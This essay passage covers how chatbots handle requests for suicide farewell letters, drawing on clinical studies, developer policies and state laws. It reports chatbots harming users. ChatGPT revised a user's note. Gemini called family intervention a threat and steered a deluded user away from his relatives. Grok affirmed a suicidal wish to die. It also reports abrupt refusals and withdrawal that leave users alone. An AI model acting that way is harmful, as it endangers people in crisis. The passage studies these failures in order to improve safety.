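
A fixed refusal with a phone number is predictable, and a developer can test it thoroughly. It also avoids hours of improvised conversation with someone in danger, during which safeguards have tended to weaken. Frances, whom Freedenthal quotes, thinks people with suicidal thoughts shouldn't discuss them with chatbots at all, because chatbots' tendency to validate users can turn an impulse into an act. On that view, a chatbot should give the shortest reply that is safe.

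The drawback is that the user may feel dismissed just when they have revealed the most. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured a milder form of this withdrawal. They invented five clients who each disclose seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. Each client discloses one factor per message, in a different order. Forty-three American therapists and trainees put these disclosures into their own words and sent them to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then marked whether each of its 829 replies named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the user to keep talking.

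The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but it gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited further conversation in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as disclosures added up. The estimated chance of one fell from about 5% when a client mentioned past self-injury in the first message to 0.8% when the same disclosure came seventh. The odds that the model named the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, so a failure to notice the risk doesn't explain the drop in invitations.

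The study covers one model, which most people have never used, and none of the clients asked for a letter. Failing to invite someone to say more is also different from refusing to help, and therapists' ratings can't show how a suicidal person would have reacted. But a bare refusal is more abrupt than a sympathetic reply without such an invitation, so the worry applies to it at least as strongly. Saltz and Leibowicz write that cutting off a conversation may itself be harmful because it abandons a user in crisis. They add that a hotline referral isn't a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together. Some people also avoid hotlines because they fear being hospitalized involuntarily.

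### Declining the letter and asking about safety

A chatbot can decline to write a farewell note and still engage with the user. It could connect the request with what the user said earlier, and ask directly whether they are thinking of ending their life and whether they might act tonight. Crisis hotlines use a similar sequence called QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which people without clinical training can learn. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one expert they consulted suggested thinking of chatbots in this role, as a first contact that asks questions and directs people to care.

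Judd and colleagues cite research in clinical settings that found no sign that asking about suicide puts the idea in someone's head, which is a common fear, and some signs that asking reduces suicidal thoughts. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. This research involved human helpers, and a chatbot's question may not have the same effect.

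Freedenthal's essay also retells the story of an anonymous woman, a mother and software engineer, who says that showing ChatGPT her suicide letter saved her life. She had been setting alarms three minutes apart to get through the day. When she decided to die, she gave ChatGPT the letter. It praised the writing, then disputed her reasons for dying one by one, drawing on things she had told it in earlier conversations.

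ChatGPT helped Sophie Rottenberg revise her note, but in the woman's account it responded to much the same kind of text as a disclosure, not a draft to improve. The woman's story is testimony, and it can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently or how often such a reply works. Only people who survived a similar exchange can write about it afterward. Freedenthal herself warns that anecdotes aren't research and mentions a viral story of a medical rescue by ChatGPT that turned out to be a hoax. The account does show that a chatbot can engage closely with a farewell letter without working on its wording.

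The main objection to staying in the conversation is that it may keep the user talking to a machine when they need a person, as in Zane Shamblin's last conversation. Whiteside answers that a chatbot should act less like a therapist and more like a bridge to other people, and should push harder towards human contact the more distressed the user is. In an acute crisis, she thinks it should help the user through the next ten minutes while connecting them to 988. By that standard, even a long and sympathetic conversation fails if it never leads the user to another person.

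### Offering a different text

The chatbot could also keep its role as a writing assistant and change what it writes. The clearest example comes from *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models the same 116-turn conversation with Lee, a fictional man who had come to believe that reality was a simulation. Lee then asked for a letter explaining this to his family, which GPT-5.2 declined to write.

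GPT-5.2 said it couldn't write a letter that presented the simulation as literal truth, but it offered "a different kind of letter". In its draft, Lee tells his family that his thoughts have been frightening him and that he can no longer carry this alone. He would still have a letter to send them, and it might prompt them to come to him.

Gemini 3 Pro also declined to write Lee's letter. Its stated reason was that his relatives would take the letter as a sign of a breakdown and might try to get him treated, which it described as a threat. A test that recorded only whether the model wrote the letter would have passed both replies, although Gemini's directed Lee away from his family and the other directed him towards them.

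Nicholls and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a user so attached to his delusion would accept the substitute. They also collected only one response per model for this request, so GPT-5.2 might not respond the same way every time. Lee's case is also hard to apply to a suicidal user. Lee wanted his family to read the letter now, whereas a farewell letter is meant to be read after the writer's death, and its writer may be hiding their state from the people the substitute would address. A user who asked for one thing and received another could reasonably feel tricked.

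The chatbot should instead offer to write something that needs an answer, such as a message asking a sister to come over this evening, because even a warm letter telling the family how much they mean to the user could serve as a farewell note. It should ask whom the user trusts before suggesting a recipient, since home may be part of the problem. Whiteside suggests that chatbots could help distressed users explain to someone how they would like to be supported, and chatbots are well suited to this kind of writing.

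### Choosing between the replies

Declining to write the farewell letter, asking about safety and offering help with a different text work better together than alone. The order depends on urgency. Someone who might act tonight needs to talk to a person before getting help with a message, while someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go may have time to discuss what they wanted the letter to achieve.

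The response should also depend on how openly the user has disclosed the risk. After a faint hint, a chatbot might ask one question and write the letter if the answer is reassuring. After a plain disclosure, it has more reason to decline whatever the user answers. A simple calculation shows why. Let *C* be the harm of refusing a safe user and *H* the harm of writing the letter for a user at risk. Suppose that a question does a safe user a tenth as much harm as a refusal, and that half of the users at risk answer it honestly and don't get the letter.

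| | 1 in 20 requests is risky | 1 in 5 requests is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first beats always writing the letter if | *H* > 3.8*C* | *H* > 0.8*C* |
| Always declining beats asking first if | *H* > 34.2*C* | *H* > 7.2*C* |

Nobody knows the real values of *H* and *C*, and the other numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Asking is worthwhile even if the harm of a letter is modest, because a question is such a small burden. Once the user has said something that raises the risk, declining makes sense at a much lower level of harm.

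The calculation assumes that declining does no harm to the user at risk, but Judd's results give reason to doubt this. The harm should be smaller when the chatbot stays in the conversation and offers other help, so the figures in the bottom row don't justify a cold refusal.

A chatbot may also have to change course after it has helped. Nicholls and colleagues thought the strongest replies in their study acknowledged that the model had contributed to the problem, explained the change and preserved the relationship with the user. Claude Opus 4.5 did this most consistently. A chatbot that has drafted half a farewell letter could similarly admit that it shouldn't have started, though nobody has tested whether this helps real users.

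### Adults who have made up their minds

Some adults will object that their preparations are none of the chatbot's business, since suicide is legal in many countries and a letter harms no one. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company aims to maximise users' autonomy to the extent that doing so is "safe and feasible". Sam Altman, its chief executive, has described the company's internal motto as treating adult users like adults. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, tells the model to lean towards autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only the person who asks.

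The best reply to the objection is that writing the letter may deprive a person in a brief crisis of a chance to survive. Someone with a settled wish to die loses little if the chatbot declines, because they can write the letter themselves, today or next month. This reasoning justifies withholding the letter more easily than it justifies lecturing the user or reporting them. Its supporters should admit that it also treats everyone who discloses suicidal thoughts as if they might be in a passing crisis, including people who have lived with such thoughts for decades and know their own minds well.

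Lawful assisted dying is the clearest case for helping. Someone whose doctors have approved their request is in much the same position as any other dying person who wants help with letters to their children. A chatbot can't verify the approval, and a suicidal user could falsely claim it. But a false claim would get them a letter, not information about methods, so the chatbot can reasonably accept a consistent account after asking a question or two. It can't reasonably accept the claim if the user has just described acute despair and mentions the law only after a refusal.

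### Writers and fiction

Novelists, poets and memoirists have long written about suicide, and many have drawn on their own suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that refused to help with any story mentioning a suicide note would be of little use to them, and might also do harm. Freedenthal argues that treating suicide as a forbidden subject encourages secrecy and stigma, and can make people feel rejected. In September 2025, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult who asks for a fictional story depicting a suicide.

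Under this policy, a chatbot still has to tell when a story has stopped being fiction, and models are bad at checking. Nicholls and colleagues found that when Grok 4.1 Fast gave some of its most harmful replies, its reasoning sometimes recorded that the user appeared to be role-playing, but it never asked the user whether this was true. Its replies were especially poor for Lee's suicidal message, which he had phrased as a metaphor. Grok affirmed his wish to die in four of five repeated runs.

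A novelist could have answered a question such as whether the story is about them in one line. Some writers will find even that question intrusive, and they have a point if the chatbot keeps asking. Once the writer has answered and nothing in the text suggests a real farewell, the chatbot should help with the scene.

### Whether to tell anyone else

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist. Many people hide such thoughts. Freedenthal cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let others know, directly or indirectly, that they were considering it. In some cases, a chatbot may therefore receive the only warning, and alerting someone else could save a life.

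Alerts could also end disclosures, because the users who most fear a police visit will stop confiding in the chatbot if they expect one. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be dangerous for members of minorities who face a higher risk of police violence, and that people conceal suicidal thoughts to avoid involuntary hospitalisation. Clinicians accept a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. But they have met the patient, and the law regulates what they may disclose, while most chatbots operate without comparable rules.

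In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report threats against other people to the police but would not report self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Its later trusted-contact feature is a compromise, because the user chooses who is alerted, but a person determined to hide their thoughts won't nominate anyone. A chatbot could raise the option when a user first mentions a low mood, long before any request for a farewell note.

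### Minors

The case for autonomy is much weaker for children, and few people would defend a chatbot writing a farewell letter for a 13-year-old. People disagree about how much a chatbot should say to a child about suicide and whom it should tell. Altman announced that OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction, and would notify parents or the authorities when a minor revealed suicidal thoughts.

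A blanket ban on the subject would risk the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues warn about. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes a less drastic approach, in which teenagers should get stronger safeguards, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek support offline, and should be urged to contact emergency services when the risk is imminent. This is close to declining to write the farewell letter and offering another text instead.

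Notifying parents is often right, but not when a parent is the source of the danger, and a 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a 13-year-old. Such rules depend on knowing the user's age. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and xAI allows people to use Grok from age 13, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that young users can often misstate their age.

### What the developers' rules cover

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. On suicide, the Spec tells models not to encourage or enable self-harm. Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using Claude to facilitate, promote or glamorise suicide. The company's constitution for Claude says it should always point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app say it should not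 produce dangerous outputs, including instructions for suicide.

Other developers' rules vary. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, xAI classed self-harm as a "critical harm" and prohibited Grok from promoting or facilitating harm to the user's own life. The self-harm category in Meta's Llama Guard covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse it. DeepSeek's terms of use didn't mention the subject.

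Bans on giving suicide instructions or on encouraging or glamorising suicide don't cover an ordinary farewell letter. Bans on "enabling" or "facilitating" suicide are broad enough to include one, but a reader could fairly argue that writing a letter enables nothing, because a person can die without one. Developers could settle this by stating that after a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the model shouldn't write farewell messages or otherwise help them prepare for their death, and by describing what it should offer instead.

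The rule about staying in the conversation is disputed. The Raines allege that OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm until May 2024, when the company told it not to change the subject or end the conversation. They say this put engagement before safety. Many clinicians would consider the earlier rule worse, because it called for refusal and nothing more. Both views can be right if the fault lay in what ChatGPT did during those conversations. A chatbot that keeps talking needs an equally firm rule about which tasks to refuse.

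### Classifiers, model switching and human review

Published rules only describe how a chatbot is meant to behave, so companies also add safeguards outside the model. A classifier could be trained to detect when a user discloses suicidal thoughts and later asks for a goodbye message. If the software then only shows a banner, the user still gets the message, while blocking the reply and leaving the screen blank is an abrupt refusal. It would be better to add instructions telling the model to decline the task and ask about the user's safety.

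Some indirect evidence supports switching to a safer model in the middle of a conversation. Nicholls and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their method amounts to a switch. An earlier model, GPT-5.0 Instant, had written the chatbot's side of the long conversation with Lee, and each tested model continued the conversation as if it had written those replies itself. Human raters scored the new replies from 0 to 3 for safe behaviours, such as concern and referral. GPT-5.2's average rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after the first 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79.

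GPT-4o's safety score instead fell from 0.71 to 0.31 over the same stretch, and to 0.15 with the full history. Switching models can therefore make a conversation that has gone wrong safer, but only if the new model responds to the history with more caution. These scores come from a test about delusions, and a user's single remark about wanting to die would give the new model much less information.

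OpenAI reported that the share of suicide-related responses meeting its standards rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of the model. This comparison doesn't measure how much classifiers, switching or trusted contacts contribute. OpenAI appears to have published no separate figures for those measures or for farewell letters.

The evidence for personal handovers is better than the evidence for giving out phone numbers. Clinicians call it a warm handoff when one helper introduces the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As far as they knew in early 2026, no chatbot company connected suicidal users directly to a person. Whiteside wants the companies to help pay for crisis services so that 988 can take such handovers.

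Freedenthal proposes that companies employ clinicians to take over conversations with people who intend to act soon. The number of users makes this difficult but conceivable. If 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, spending five minutes reviewing each case would require 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. Half-hour conversations with all of them would require nearly 17,000. A company would need far fewer if its software could identify the most urgent cases and it reserved clinicians for those. A request for a farewell letter from a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts would be a sensible reason to bring in a clinician.

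### What California and New York require

Both states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025 that require operators to plan for suicidal users. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires an operator to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, and the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service when it detects either. The chatbot must also remind users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

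California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol online. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

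Neither law clearly covers a general assistant. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which arguably describes ChatGPT, but it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. New York's is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could argue that its assistant isn't designed for this, even if some people use it that way.

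If the laws apply, a reply that contains both a crisis line and a farewell letter would satisfy the duty to refer in both states. New York's duty to "address" suicidal ideation might require more, but the word is vague. California's ban on suicide content is more likely to cover the letter itself. A plaintiff could argue that a farewell letter written for a suicidal user is plainly suicide content. The operator could answer that the law targets material that promotes or explains suicide, and that a loving letter to the user's children does neither.

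California's reporting rules also won't reveal how often chatbots write farewell letters. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, but they don't have to count the letters. If a chatbot gave a crisis line and then wrote the letter, the state would count the reply as a referral.
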